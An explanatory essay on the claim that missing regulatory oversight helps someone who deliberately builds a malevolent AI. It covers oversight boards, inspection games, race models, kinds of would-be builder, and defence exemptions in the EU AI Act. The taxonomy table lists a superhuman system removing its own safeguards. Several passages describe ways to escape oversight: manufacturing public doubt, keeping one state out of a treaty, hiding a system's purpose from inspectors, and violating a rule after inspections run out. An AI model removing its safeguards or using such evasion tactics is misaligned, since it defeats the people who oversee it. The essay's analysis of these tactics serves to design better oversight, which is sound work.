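# Absence of Regulatory Oversight as a Condition for Building a Malicious AI: The Argument and Its Counterpoints

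## What does the claim say, and where does it come from?

A malicious AI, also called a malevolent AI, is a system that its makers deliberately design to harm people or serve an illegitimate end. Most AI safety research deals with systems that turn out to be dangerous without anyone intending it. A much smaller literature covers who might build a dangerous system on purpose and what would make this easier. One proposed factor is the absence of regulatory oversight, because a group with bad intentions faces one fewer obstacle if no outside body examines AI research.

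The claim goes back to a short 2016 paper by Federico Pistono and Roman Yampolskiy, *Unethical Research: How to Create a Malevolent Artificial Intelligence*. The paper describes in general terms the circumstances that would favour someone trying to build a malevolent AI, and its contents are much less alarming than its subtitle. Pistono was an independent researcher who had written a book on automation and jobs. Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, had come to AI from computer security.

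### Why they wrote it

Pistono and Yampolskiy modelled their work on security research, where people publish the attacks they discover as well as the defences, so that defenders know what to prepare for. AI safety had hundreds of papers on how to make a machine safe but, to their knowledge, none on how somebody might make a malevolent one. In *Fighting malevolent AI*, an article for general readers published in The Conversation in June 2016, Yampolskiy compared the work to that of a medical researcher who studies how a disease arises and spreads in order to fight it.

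The two also left out design details that would help a malicious person if those details were not already obvious and had no quick fix. They asked colleagues who find specific dangers to publish solutions first. They ran no experiment and were not designing or building a malevolent AI, although the World Economic Forum republished the popular article under Yampolskiy's name as *These researchers are deliberately designing a malevolent AI machine*.

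Pistono and Yampolskiy divide the ways an AI system can go bad by whether its designer intended harm. The unintended causes are errors in design or programming, badly chosen goals and hardware failures. People can also build harmful software on purpose, as they already do with computer viruses, and Pistono and Yampolskiy think this could be a much more serious problem for humanity. They don't always keep the two categories separate. They write that an AI can "become malevolent" by accident, and their definition of unfriendly AI includes systems that are merely indifferent to people. The claim about oversight makes the most sense when "malevolent" refers only to deliberate design, since only a deliberate builder has a motive to keep overseers away.

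In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) use the term "malicious use" for the intentional use of AIs to cause harm. This differs from building a malicious AI, because a person can do it with an ordinary system that somebody else made in good faith.

The split by intention came out of a classification that Yampolskiy had worked out some months before. Yampolskiy (2015), in *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI*, asked of any dangerous system when it became dangerous, before or after deployment (its release into use), and what made it so. Four kinds of cause and two points in time give eight pathways:

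| Cause | Before deployment | After deployment |
|---|---|---|
| On purpose | A military builds autonomous weapons; an insider sabotages a project | Hackers corrupt a safe system, or a user orders it to break the law |
| By mistake | Designers give the system goals that do not match human values | Undetected bugs surface; the system misreads a command |
| Environment | People obtain a complete system from an unknown source, such as a signal from space | A cosmic ray flips a bit in the hardware |
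| Independently | A self-improving system develops goals of its own | A superhuman system removes the safeguards its designers added |

Yampolskiy judged deliberate design the most dangerous cause and the hardest to defend against, because a person who sets out to build a bad system can include every other kind of flaw in it. His argument is about how bad the result could be and does not estimate how often anyone would try. He added that very little would prevent such projects until making a malevolent AI is a crime. The claim about oversight is similar, except that an oversight board reviews a plan instead of punishing an act as criminal law does.

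### The argument about oversight boards

The idea of an oversight board predates the idea of a malicious builder. Yampolskiy (2013), in *Artificial Intelligence Safety Engineering*, argued that research towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to solve problems in any domain, is unethical because such a system could improve itself until it outcompetes humans at everything. He also argued that it might be conscious, in which case experiments on it could make it suffer. Societies already ban or restrict human cloning, some medical and psychological experiments, and research on great apes, and have moratoriums on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. He wanted similar limits on AGI research.

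He proposed an oversight board (he called it a review board), a panel of AI experts that would have to review research proposals before work went ahead, much as review boards do in medicine. The panel would decide whether a project was ordinary AI for a limited domain or might lead to AGI. Projects that might lead to AGI would lose their funding or face a partial or complete ban, with a possible exception for safety work. Yampolskiy's blog post *Is Artificial Superintelligence Research Ethical?*, from May 2013, contains the same proposal almost word for word. He also makes the comparison with cloning in *What to Do with the Singularity Paradox?*, where he discusses Anthony Berglas's suggestion to outlaw the production of more powerful processors.

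Yampolskiy and Fox (2014) take a softer position in *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence*, an expanded version of the chapter. They object to AGI research that lacks "careful safety design in advance", and their proposed board could choose anything from supervision to a complete ban. They also give the nearest thing to evidence that boards work. Institutional review boards have overseen university research in medicine and the social sciences since the 1970s, and have regulated experiments despite having limited formal power to enforce their decisions. The Asilomar conference, also in the 1970s, drew up safety rules for work with recombinant DNA (genetic material combined from different organisms). Scientists have largely kept to those rules, though breaking them might have given some an edge over their rivals.

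These are decent precedents for researchers who want to stay in good standing with their colleagues, but they have little bearing on a group that means harm. The 2013 proposal doesn't mention such a group. Its concern was that well-meaning people would build something they could not control. Others who noticed the gap in regulation had the same worry. *Should Pandora's Brain Be Regulated?*, an essay from The Hastings Center, a bioethics institute, complains that many rules cover biological experiments that might inadvertently produce a "smart" laboratory animal, while none cover engineering that could lead to superhuman AI. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) makes a related but milder proposal that research programmes and funding agencies explain why general intelligence is valuable in the first place.

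What Pistono and Yampolskiy did in 2016 was to look at the board from the other side, as an obstacle in the way of a malicious group. Their reasoning goes like this:

1. Societies have banned or severely restricted some research, such as human cloning and the development of biochemical weapons, because it offends against law and human values and might do irreparable harm.
2. AGI research belongs in the same class, for the two reasons Yampolskiy gave in 2013.
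3. A board of experts that checked every proposal for its potential to lead to AGI would stop the creation of an uncontrolled AGI (they think this very unlikely), or severely limit it, or at the very least slow it down.
4. So a group that has decided to create a malevolent AI does better if no such board exists. Preventing a global board "would increase its probability of succeeding".

The argument has a gap between its last two steps, because the board is supposed to hold back uncontrolled AGI but the conclusion is about malevolent AI. The conclusion follows if a malevolent AI has to be an AGI or come out of AGI research. But the board would classify projects by how general they are rather than by their purpose, so a harmful system with a narrow purpose would count as ordinary AI. For a malevolent AGI, the inference seems sound if the board has some authority over the malicious group, since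 whatever slows everyone's AGI research would then slow the group's as well.

Pistono and Yampolskiy foresee two ways a group could keep the board from being created. One is to spread public doubt about the dangers of AGI and help make the subject partisan, which might delay or prevent the board. They point to evolution and climate change, where scientists overwhelmingly agree but much of the public believes that the experts are still arguing.

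The other route is to keep one state out of a treaty against AGI. They imagine that all the major nations eventually sign such a treaty, but a group persuades or corrupts one government, preferably a small one, into staying outside it. One exception is enough, and they think it reasonable to assume that somebody will eventually find one.

They put no numbers on this, but if each of *n* states stays out with probability *p*, independently of the rest, the chance that at least one stays out is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With 190 states and a *p* of 1 per cent, that comes to about 85 per cent. The independence is doubtful, since states put pressure on one another to sign, and a refuge is useful only to a group that can do its work there. The route also fits poorly with the claim it is supposed to illustrate, because the easier it is to find a country outside the treaty, the less a board would have hindered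 the group, and the less the board's absence matters.

### How the claim changed as it spread

Technology sites covered the paper within days or weeks, and some ranked the importance of missing oversight. According to SiliconANGLE's *New research paper explains how to create a malevolent AI* (2016), an organisation with such plans would "first and foremost" resist any oversight of its research. The blogger Gaskell went further and named a lack of regulatory oversight, "either inside the company or more widely", as the most important factor. Popular Science's *Researchers Try To Preemptively Imagine The Worst Things A.I. Could Do* stayed closer to the paper, listing missing oversight and closed source code (code its makers keep private) as two ways to make a harmful AI without warning the world, without ranking them. The article ends sceptically, remarking that the worst outcomes in the paper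 are things humans have already done, or threatened to do, to themselves.

Pistono and Yampolskiy do not rank missing oversight above the other conditions. They list several risky practices, such as releasing a system without testing it, and then discuss two "design mistakes" more closely, missing oversight and secrecy. If anything, they use stronger wording for closed source, which they call "one of the key pieces". When Yampolskiy described the research for The Conversation, he covered its motive, the possible builders and the possible harms, and did not mention an oversight board. This is weak evidence, because popular articles leave a lot out, but the omission would be strange if he thought the board mattered most.

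The words "inside the company" change the claim more than the ranking does. External oversight means checks on a developer by bodies it does not control, such as regulators, courts and independent auditors. Internal oversight means checks within the developer, such as a board committee, a safety team, rules on who can access what, and channels for staff to object. Many specialists want both. *Towards best practices in AGI safety* (2023) reports a survey of 51 experts from AGI companies, universities and civil society. Of these, 98 per cent at least somewhat agreed that the companies should assess risks before deployment, which a firm can do itself, and the same share agreed that third parties should audit the models.

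The 2016 argument concerns only external oversight by a single global board backed by a treaty. The sentence that introduces the topic is looser, mentioning the "absence of oversight by qualified experts", which a generous reader could take to include a panel within a firm. Corporations are also on the list of possible builders, but Pistono and Yampolskiy never discuss how a company governs itself. Gaskell's addition may well be right, but it is a separate claim that needs its own evidence.

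Pistono and Yampolskiy argue from analogy and from what a rational group would want, without presenting evidence. They have no data on projects with and without oversight, and they do not estimate how much an oversight board would lower anyone's chances of building a malicious AI.

### What kind of condition?

Calling missing oversight a "condition" for building a malevolent AI can mean three things. A necessary condition is one the outcome requires, as a fire requires oxygen. A sufficient condition guarantees the outcome by itself, as unplugging a lamp guarantees that it goes out. A contributing condition only makes the outcome more likely. Rain contributes to car accidents, for example, although many accidents happen on dry roads and most drives in the rain end safely.

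Let *M* be the event that a malicious group succeeds in building a malevolent AI, and *O* the presence of working oversight. If missing oversight were necessary, P(*M* | *O*) would be 0, and if it were sufficient, P(*M* | not *O*) would be 1. On the contributing reading, both probabilities lie strictly between 0 and 1, and P(*M* | not *O*) is greater than P(*M* | *O*) for the same group in otherwise the same situation.

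Pistono and Yampolskiy thought an oversight board was very unlikely to stop AGI altogether, so by their account a group might still build a malevolent AI under oversight. MIT Technology Review's article *How to Create a Malevolent Artificial Intelligence* was therefore too strong when it came close to treating a lack of oversight as necessary, giving the paper's key point as that a malevolent AI is most likely to emerge "only in certain environments". A lack of oversight can't be sufficient either. Pistono and Yampolskiy expected would-be builders to differ widely in competence and success, and in 2016 the global board they had in mind did not exist, yet SiliconANGLE reported no known cases of a malevolent AI.

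That leaves the contributing reading, which is also the plain meaning of their phrase about an increased probability of success. This claim is modest. It would be true whether a board cut a group's chances from 50 per cent to 5 or only to 49, but the case for setting up a board would be much stronger with the larger cut.

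## How would missing oversight make a malicious AI more likely?

Pistono and Yampolskiy argued about one kind of research, AGI, and one kind of overseer, a global board. The argument is easier to test if it starts from the builder. Call any person, group or state that sets out to make a malevolent AI a malicious builder, and let oversight be either external or internal. The argument then goes:

1. There is, or may one day be, a malicious builder with a real chance of success if nobody interferes.
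2. Working oversight would make such a builder less likely to try, or less likely to finish.
3. The oversight reaches this builder.
4. Oversight does not help the builder in some other way by as much as it hinders, for example by holding back honest developers who would have built defences.
5. So the builder is more likely to succeed where oversight is missing.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but premise 2 has little content until someone explains how oversight would do this. There seem to be four channels, each of which works only on a certain kind of builder.

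### Four channels

Fear of getting caught may deter a builder from ever starting. Deterrence works only if the builder weighs the gains against the risks, thinks discovery is reasonably likely, and has something to lose.

Detection before completion means that overseers find the project and shut it down in time. For this to work, the builder doesn't have to be afraid or even rational, but the project has to leave traces that an outsider can recognise and last long enough for somebody to notice and act. Criminologists make a similar distinction. In *Deterrence*, a review of research on crime and punishment, Nagin separates crimes that people don't commit because they fear the consequences from crimes they can't commit because they are in prison. He calls the second effect incapacitation, and it applies only after deterrence has failed.

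An overseer can also deny the builder something the project needs and that others control, such as money, chips or a licence. Yampolskiy's proposed board would have worked this way. Nobody needs to suspect malice, because the overseer can refuse everyone who fails a general test. Denial does little, however, against a builder who already has everything the project requires.

Colleagues can hinder a malicious project by refusing to help only if the builder needs people who don't share the aim, which isn't the case for someone working alone or with a group of true believers. Those colleagues must understand the project well enough to see what it is for, and they need some reason to think that objecting will have an effect. Oversight can give them that reason by providing somebody to report to and a law that protects people who report.

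The channels overlap, because the prospect of colleagues finding out can itself deter. According to Nagin, censure by friends and family and the loss of social and economic standing may hurt an offender far more than the official punishment does. Besides denial, the 2016 paper also touches on failure of detection. When Pistono and Yampolskiy discuss closed source software, they imagine a group working in almost total obscurity, with nobody screening or monitoring it.

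### How much difference could it make?

For a single group, the chance of building a malevolent AI is a product of three factors:

P(builds) = P(intent) × P(capability, given intent) × P(nobody stops it, given both)

Deterrence lowers the first factor, denial of resources lowers the second, and detection lowers the third. Colleagues who refuse to take part can lower the second factor if they are skilled and leave, or the third if they report what they have seen. Because the factors multiply, halving any one of them halves the result, and oversight can still help a lot when one channel doesn't work against a particular builder.

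When there are several groups, their number matters too. The formula for states staying out of a treaty applies again, with *n* as the number of groups and *p* as each group's chance of success. Pistono and Yampolskiy thought it important to understand how many would-be builders there could be, but they did not estimate the number. Nobody has good estimates for the other quantities either, so the following figures are only illustrative.

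Suppose 20 groups are able to try to build a malevolent AI. Each has a 1 per cent chance of wanting to, and a group that tries succeeds half the time if nobody interferes. Without oversight, each group's chance of building one, *p*, is 0.01 × 0.5, or 0.5 per cent. If oversight stops 80 per cent of the attempts that would otherwise succeed, *p* falls to 0.1 per cent for the groups under oversight.

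| Oversight | Chance that at least one of the 20 groups succeeds |
|---|---|
| None | 9.5 per cent |
| Stops 80 per cent of attempts, covers all 20 groups | 2.0 per cent |
| Stops 80 per cent of attempts, covers 15 groups | 3.9 per cent |
| Stops every attempt, covers 15 groups | 2.5 per cent |

When oversight covers only 15 of the 20 groups, the other five account for most of the remaining risk. Together, those five have a 2.5 per cent chance of producing at least one success, against 1.5 per cent for the 15 covered groups. Perfect oversight of 15 groups is also worse than fairly good oversight of all 20. At least in this example, an overseer who already stops most attempts would reduce the risk more by covering the remaining groups than by overseeing the same 15 more strictly.

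The partial-coverage figures are probably too low, since they don't account for malicious builders moving their work to avoid oversight. If half of the would-be builders in the covered groups did so, the 3.9 per cent figure would rise to 6.8 per cent.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns of a similar risk from careless developers, called the "unilateralist's curse". When many actors can each take a step alone, the least cautious of them may determine the outcome for everyone.

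The formula holds only if the groups are independent. If all 20 succeed or fail together, the chance of at least one success without oversight is 0.5 per cent. As long as each group's own chance stays at 0.5 per cent, dependence between the groups cannot raise the total above 10 per cent (20 × 0.5), so the independent figure of 9.5 per cent is close to the maximum.

Dependence between the groups is more worrying when it raises *p* itself, because the 10 per cent ceiling then rises too. One group's stolen or published work could make the next group more capable, and a rumour about one project could give other groups a motive to start their own. Oversight can also make the groups' chances depend on each other. If "stops 80 per cent" means that oversight works against every group four times out of five and against none the fifth time, the overall chance hardly changes (1.9 per cent instead of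 2.0). But when oversight fails, the chance is back at 9.5 per cent, while the overseers may believe oversight is still working.

### What happens when builders and inspectors respond to each other

The 80 per cent in the example was fixed, but real overseers adjust to what they think developers are doing, and developers adjust to the overseers. Game theorists model this as an inspection game. The subject grew out of work on arms control and disarmament in the 1960s, according to *Inspection games*, a handbook survey by Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir (2002).

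In a simple version, a developer chooses whether to break a rule, here by working on a malevolent AI, and at the same time an inspector chooses whether to inspect. A developer who breaks the rule gains *b* if there is no inspection and loses *f* if there is one. A developer who keeps the rule gets 0. The inspector loses *c* by inspecting and *d*, which is larger than *c*, if a violation goes uninspected. This version assumes that an inspection always finds the violation and prevents the damage.

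Neither side can settle on a fixed choice. If the inspector always looks, nobody breaks the rule and looking is a waste of money. If the inspector therefore stops looking, breaking the rule pays, and then inspections become worthwhile again. The only equilibrium (a pair of strategies from which neither side gains by departing alone) has both sides acting at random, each with a probability that leaves the other indifferent:

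- If inspections happen with probability *q*, a violator can expect (1 − *q*)*b* − *qf*. This is zero, the same as for keeping the rule, when *q* = *b*/(*b* + *f*).
- If violations happen with probability *v*, skipping an inspection costs the inspector *vd* on average and carrying one out costs *c*. These are equal when *v* = *c*/*d*.

The formula for inspections includes the penalty *f*, but the formula for violations does not. If *b* = 10, *f* = 40, *c* = 1 and *d* = 20, the inspector looks 20 per cent of the time and the developer breaks the rule 5 per cent of the time. Doubling the penalty to 80 reduces inspections to about 11 per cent but leaves violations at 5 per cent. Because fewer violations are then inspected, the chance of an uncaught violation, the kind that matters with a malevolent AI, rises from 4.0 to 4.4 per cent.

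This result comes from Tsebelis (1989), in *The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis*. It contradicts well-known advice from the economics of crime, which Spengler, of the University of York, describes as combining the highest possible penalty with the least possible effort at detection. Tsebelis's main example was police and speeding drivers, and he extended it to regulated industries and the agencies that watch them. He argued that it is a mistake to treat a rational opponent like the weather. The chance of rain doesn't depend on whether people carry umbrellas, but police who notice that a higher fine has made drivers behave will turn to other work, and the drivers will then speed up again. Rewarding good behaviour fails for the same reason.

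On this view, reducing violations requires changing the inspector's incentives. In the example, either halving the cost of an inspection or doubling the inspector's loss from a missed violation halves the violation rate to 2.5 per cent. If Tsebelis is right, legislators worried about malevolent AI should focus less on the size of fines and more on making inspections cheaper and holding regulators accountable for the violations they miss.

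Other theorists soon objected. Bianco argued, in an exchange with Tsebelis published as *Crime and Punishment* (Bianco, Ordeshook and Tsebelis 1990), that the game should be modeled as repeated instead of played once. *Are Equilibrium Strategies Unaffected by Incentives?* (Hirshleifer and Rasmusen 1992) showed that the result fails when the policy-maker moves first. If both sides move at once, the result holds only when the available policies are discrete (inspect or don't) and the change in payoffs is small enough.

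Ishikawa and Fontanari (2025) present a more recent challenge in *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game*. They simulated limited numbers of citizens and inspectors who copy more successful peers, and found that high penalties do suppress crime. The effect vanishes when inspectors are extremely rare compared with citizens, as AI regulators seem to be. But people who might build a malevolent AI are few and secretive and can't learn much by copying one another, so these simulations probably apply more to tax evasion than to AI.

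The objection about who moves first seems the most important. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2016), which builds on Michael Maschler's work from 1966, analyses an inspector who announces an inspection rate in advance and must keep to it. With the original numbers, if the inspector commits to inspecting 21 per cent of the time, a violator's expected payoff is 0.79 × 10 − 0.21 × 40, or −0.5. Complying yields 0, so a rational developer always complies.

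The inspector also gains, because its average cost per round is 0.21, compared with 1 in the equilibrium without commitment. The commitment needed again depends on the penalty, and with *f* at 80, a commitment to 12 per cent would be enough.

Tsebelis had considered this possibility and rejected it. He reasoned that once a higher inspection rate has stopped the violations, the police will want to reduce it, so no rate other than *b*/(*b* + *f*) can last. His reasoning fits an agency that is free to relax, but not one that must, by law, inspect a set share of projects chosen by lot. Von Stengel imagines a "roulette wheel" or some other random device whose probabilities outsiders can verify. An overseer without such a commitment would struggle to sustain its success, because a long run without violations looks like a good reason to cut the budget.

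Commitment also has limits. In von Stengel's model, the inspector has a fixed number of inspections to spread over a longer stretch of time. The other side obeys the rule until the last inspection is used, then breaks it. One of his examples is a thief who steals nuclear material in instalments and gets the big reward only after collecting enough for a bomb. A long AI project with most of its payoff at the end is similar, and a regulator that visibly ran out of money each autumn would struggle to deter violations for the rest of the year.

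Inspections can also miss violations. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) describes a general version of the game in which an inspection catches a violator with probability λ. In the example above, the inspection rate needed to deter becomes *b*/(λ(*b* + *f*)). If inspections catch half of all violations, the inspector has to inspect 40 per cent of the time instead of 20. If they catch fewer than one in five, even constant inspection does not deter, because a violator still gains on average. For AI, λ may be the most important number in the game, since an inspector can examine a system with a hidden purpose and find nothing wrong.

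### Penalties that come too late

The evidence on ordinary crime also suggests that harsher penalties add little deterrence. Nagin concludes that the certainty of getting caught deters much more than the severity of the punishment. *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), a summary for policy-makers by NIJ, the US Justice Department's research agency, repeats this finding.

He relies on five studies of imprisonment that he finds convincing. One found that the imminent threat of even a short jail term made people much more likely to pay overdue fines. Another found that arrest rates were about 20 per cent lower among Californians who faced a much longer sentence for a third serious offence. The other three found no convincing effect from longer sentences for gun crime in Richmond, Virginia, or from reaching the age at which offenders are tried in adult courts.

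These studies cover robbers, car thieves and people who owe money. Somebody planning an AI project over months or years would presumably calculate more carefully, so a severe penalty might deter them more. But penalties have a limit. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, points out that a person with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 the same as one of $30,000, because there is nothing more to take. His other example is an electricity company with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant able to cause billions in losses. Shavell was writing about how much care people take to avoid accidents, but the same limit applies to deliberate harm. Prison terms are also limited, since nobody can serve more than one lifetime.

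Malicious builders who expect to gain power or to die are especially hard to deter with legal penalties. A builder seeking power risks punishment only if the project fails, because success would put them in control of the courts or beyond their reach. Pistono and Yampolskiy's list of possible builders also includes doomsday cults and people who want to commit suicide by AI, who have little reason to fear a fine or a prison sentence.

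The inspection game gives a rough idea of how hard such people are to deter. If the penalty stays at 40 but the prize rises from 10 to 1,000, the inspector has to look 96 per cent of the time to make the attempt unattractive. If the penalty is zero, the required rate is 100 per cent whatever the prize. If getting caught still leaves the builder better off than never having tried, there is no mixed equilibrium. Tsebelis notes, in discussing economic sanctions, that when the penalty is smaller than the benefit, the violation happens all the time.

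The risk of being caught early might deter even a doomsday cult, since it would lose its chance to carry out the plan and might prefer to wait for a better opportunity. But that loss comes from being stopped, and a trial after the damage would not add to it. Stopping builders like these depends almost entirely on detecting the project, denying them the means to complete it, and colleagues refusing to help, none of which requires the builders to be afraid. All three have to happen before the system is finished, which is a reason to prefer oversight of work in progress to liability or criminal law alone.

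### Rivalry between builders

Developers face competitors as well as inspectors, and competition affects how careful they are. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which *n* teams try to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a skill level drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest skill minus safety wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the level of enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster.

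Suppose no team knows any team's skill, including its own. Cutting safety by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*. The cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster if the team would have won anyway, which has probability 1/*n*. The gain and the added risk balance when *s* = μ/(*en*), so the risk of disaster is 1 − μ/(*en*), or zero if μ is larger than *en*. With μ = 1 and full enmity, the risk is 50 per cent with two teams and 80 per cent with five. Halving the enmity lowers the risk to zero for two teams and to 60 per cent for five.

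In this model, more enmity never makes the race safer, and more teams usually make it more dangerous. Economists are now familiar with the idea that competition leads to underinvestment in safety. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) adds to this work by breaking the pressure to race into its parts and estimating the size of each.

Armstrong and colleagues were more surprised by the effect of information. If each of two fully hostile teams learns its own skill, the risk at μ = 1 rises from 50 to 67 per cent. This seems to be a problem for overseers, who usually want developers to disclose more.

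*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. In its model, two firms continuously adjust their speed and can observe and respond to each other's moves. Both lose everything if a disaster happens, which becomes possible once the leading firm's capabilities get ahead of safety research. The firms race when the danger is low and hold back when it is high, and either outcome is possible in between. Restraint is harder to sustain if the firms can hide their internal capabilities for a while, because a firm that stops holding back can then build a bigger lead before its rival reacts. The results differ because teams in the 2013 model choose only once, with no chance to respond. Real developers do respond to each other, so the newer model seems the better guide on disclosure.

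Experimental evidence on how people behave in such races is limited. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of participants play a game where unsafe development moved them 1.5 steps per round instead of 1 but added to their own risk of a setback. The researchers predicted that participants would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60, but found no significant difference. An exploratory analysis of 2,888 choices by 338 people found that participants were more likely to choose the unsafe option after their opponent had just done so, and that those who were behind chose it more often than those who were ahead. The researchers looked for these patterns only after their original hypotheses had failed, so the patterns need to be tested in a new experiment. If they are confirmed,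 easing the competitive pressure between developers would reduce unsafe development more than threatening careless developers with larger losses.

The 2013 race model by Armstrong and colleagues does not describe malicious developers. Every team in it prefers a safe AI to a disaster, and the paper excludes enmity above 1, the level at which a team would prefer a disaster to a rival's success. A doomsday cult would prefer the disaster to a safe AI. A would-be dictator fits the model even worse, because a system that obeyed its owner perfectly would count as a fully safe success.

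Rivalry could still help a malicious builder indirectly. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* describes racing as likely to promote secrecy and take time and resources from safety research. Fewer people in a racing organisation would then have the time and access to notice what a malicious colleague is doing.

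## Which would-be builders could oversight reach?

The groups that oversight misses can account for most of the remaining risk, so it matters who the possible builders are. Pistono and Yampolskiy list eleven kinds and say the list is far from complete. Militaries come first, with their cyber-weapons and robot soldiers, followed by governments that want to control people or bring down other governments, and corporations that want to destroy competitors illegally. The others are villains trying to rule the world, malicious hackers, doomsday cults, depressed people looking to commit suicide by AI, psychopaths who want to be remembered in history, criminals who would use an AI to avoid taking risks themselves, people who deny that AI is risky, and AI safety researchers who would build a dangerous system to justify their funding.

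This list mixes motives with positions. A psychopath might be an amateur with a laptop or the head of a government, and an overseer would face different problems with each. People who deny the risks don't really belong on the list, because they would be careless rather than malicious. A builder's position affects how far oversight can reach more than motive does, because it determines what the builder can afford and which laws apply. The builders fall into four groups by position: states with their militaries, frontier developers (the organisations that train the most capable AI models of their time), small outside groups such as gangs and cults, and lone individuals. A state project that trains frontier models counts as a state here.

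| Group | Intent | Capability at the end of 2026 | Power of regulators |
|---|---|---|---|
| States | Dominance abroad, control at home; by far the worst record of mass killing | Very high for the few that can fund or take over a frontier project | Very little: no regulator stands above a state, and laws often exempt defence |
| Frontier developers | Mostly unknown; power or profit is a likelier motive than destruction | The highest of any private group | The most: they have known offices, assets and staff |
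| Small outside groups | Crime is common, a wish for mass destruction rare | Cannot train a frontier model, but can adapt one that others have released | Criminal law applies, but regulators seldom know the group exists |
| Lone individuals | Very few want mass destruction | The same released models, with less money and skill | Almost none before a crime |

### What is known about intent

Nobody has measured how many people would build a malevolent AI if they could. The available evidence is about people who have done great harm by other means.

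*Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (Althaus and Baumann, 2020) describes malevolence in terms of four personality traits that psychologists call the Dark Tetrad. Machiavellianism is the habit of manipulating others for power or wealth, with no concern for morality. Narcissism is an inflated sense of one's own importance. Psychopathy combines callousness, impulsiveness and a lack of guilt. Sadism is pleasure in other people's pain. The traits tend to go together, and many people have them in a mild form. Althaus and Baumann reserve the word "malevolent" for the few who have some of them to an extreme degree, and their main examples are Hitler, Stalin and Mao.

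Some writers argue that people with dark traits often rise to power, partly because narcissists and Machiavellians badly want power and fame, and partly because the traits may help them get it. Many dictators successfully presented themselves as selfless visionaries. People with dark traits might also be overrepresented among business, military and political leaders.

A standard psychopathy checklist has 20 items in two groups. One covers cruelty, grandiosity, manipulation and lack of guilt, and the other covers impulsiveness, angry reactions and a lack of realistic goals. Althaus and Baumann think that people who score high on the first and low on the second are probably more dangerous than people who score high on both, because they can control themselves. Such people have no reason to see a therapist and seldom end up in prison, where researchers have found most of the psychopaths they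 study. An AI project takes patience and planning, so a malicious builder who makes progress is likely to be one of these self-controlled people, who are also the hardest for colleagues or inspectors to recognise.

Althaus and Baumann acknowledge weaknesses in their case. Judging the personality of dead people is uncertain, and historians may look harder for dark traits in leaders who did terrible things. Political instability or extremist ideology may explain the atrocities better, and they call the evidence linking malevolent leaders to broader long-term risks "fairly weak". A leader with dark traits also isn't necessarily planning to build a malevolent AI. For example, in one of their AI scenarios, such a person runs an AI project and recklessly ignores the warning signs.

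A later essay, *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, emphasises belief more than personality. It defines fanaticism by three features: absolute certainty, a division of humanity into a sacred "us" and an evil "them", and a willingness to use any means, including brutal violence. By its count, fanaticism was a major cause of eight of the ten worst atrocities since 1800, and fanatical actors were responsible for 69 per cent of all deaths from mass violence in that period. Totalitarian regimes account for 60 per cent of the deaths, authoritarian regimes for 30 and democracies for less than 3. That leaves roughly 7 to 10 per cent for groups that were not governments.

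Many of these classifications are debatable, as the essay acknowledges, but states dominate by too wide a margin for labelling to explain. Their dominance reflects capability as well as intent, since a cult that wanted to kill millions but lacked the means does not appear in the figures. If AI gave small groups some of the power that only states had before, the historical record would understate the danger from them.

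The same essay reports a survey of 1,084 people in at least six countries, an average of at most about 180 per country. In the United States, Britain and Pakistan, 11 to 14 per cent of respondents agreed that if hell did not exist, people should create it to punish evil people forever, and gave consistent answers to two related questions. In China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey, 19 to 25 per cent did. Agreeing with a statement about hell is very different from working on a machine to create it. The survey suggests that a builder with such aims could find sympathisers, but it doesn't show how many such builders there are.

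One objection is that few people have wanted mass destruction, and most of them have been incompetent. A post on the EA Forum's *Risks from malevolent actors* page is titled "Can a terrorist attack cause human extinction? Not on priors", meaning that the past record gives little reason to expect it. Even the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which had money and trained scientists, killed far fewer people than it hoped to.

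This objection seems strong for cults and lone individuals but is much weaker for states, where people with terrible aims have commanded competent armies and civil services. The record of failure may also be skewed in the way Althaus and Baumann describe, since impulsive people get caught early and become case studies, while patient ones may never be noticed. Incompetence protects the public only as long as builders have to supply the skill themselves. Whether AI now supplies it is partly an empirical question, and cybercrime offers some evidence.

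### Would the worst builders ignore the rules?

The strongest argument against relying on oversight is that the people most willing to do harm are the least likely to comply. Unlike an honest company, a cult would not register its project or submit its plans. Oversight may therefore miss the developers who intend to build a malevolent AI while burdening the rest.

In the earlier example of 20 groups, 15 of them under oversight, every group was equally likely to have bad intentions. Suppose instead that each of the five uncovered groups has a 2.5 per cent chance of wanting to build a malevolent AI, and each covered group only a 0.5 per cent chance. The average is still 1 per cent, but the same oversight lowers the risk only from 9.6 to 6.8 per cent, instead of from 9.5 to 3.9. Even perfect oversight of the 15 would leave a risk of 6.1 per cent.

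States can exempt themselves from the rules they write. The European Union's main AI law, the AI Act, does not apply to systems that exclusively serve military, defence or national security purposes. According to the European Commission, the exemption applies regardless of what type of entity does the work, so it covers private contractors as well as ministries. The Act's *Recital 24* justifies the exemption on the grounds that the EU treaties leave national security to the member states and that public international law governs defence. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act (Official Journal of the European Union, 2024) contains a similar exemption for digital products that manufacturers develop or modify exclusively for national security or defence.

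*The AI Act National Security Exception*, a legal analysis on Verfassungsblog, argues that the AI Act's exemption contravenes earlier EU case law, so a future ruling might narrow it. The analysis also notes that national security is hard to distinguish from public security, which the Act does not exempt. Because the exemption applies only to systems used "exclusively" for exempt purposes, a system with both military and civilian uses stays within the Act, as Modulos' *AI governance for defense across military, dual-use and civilian AI* explains.

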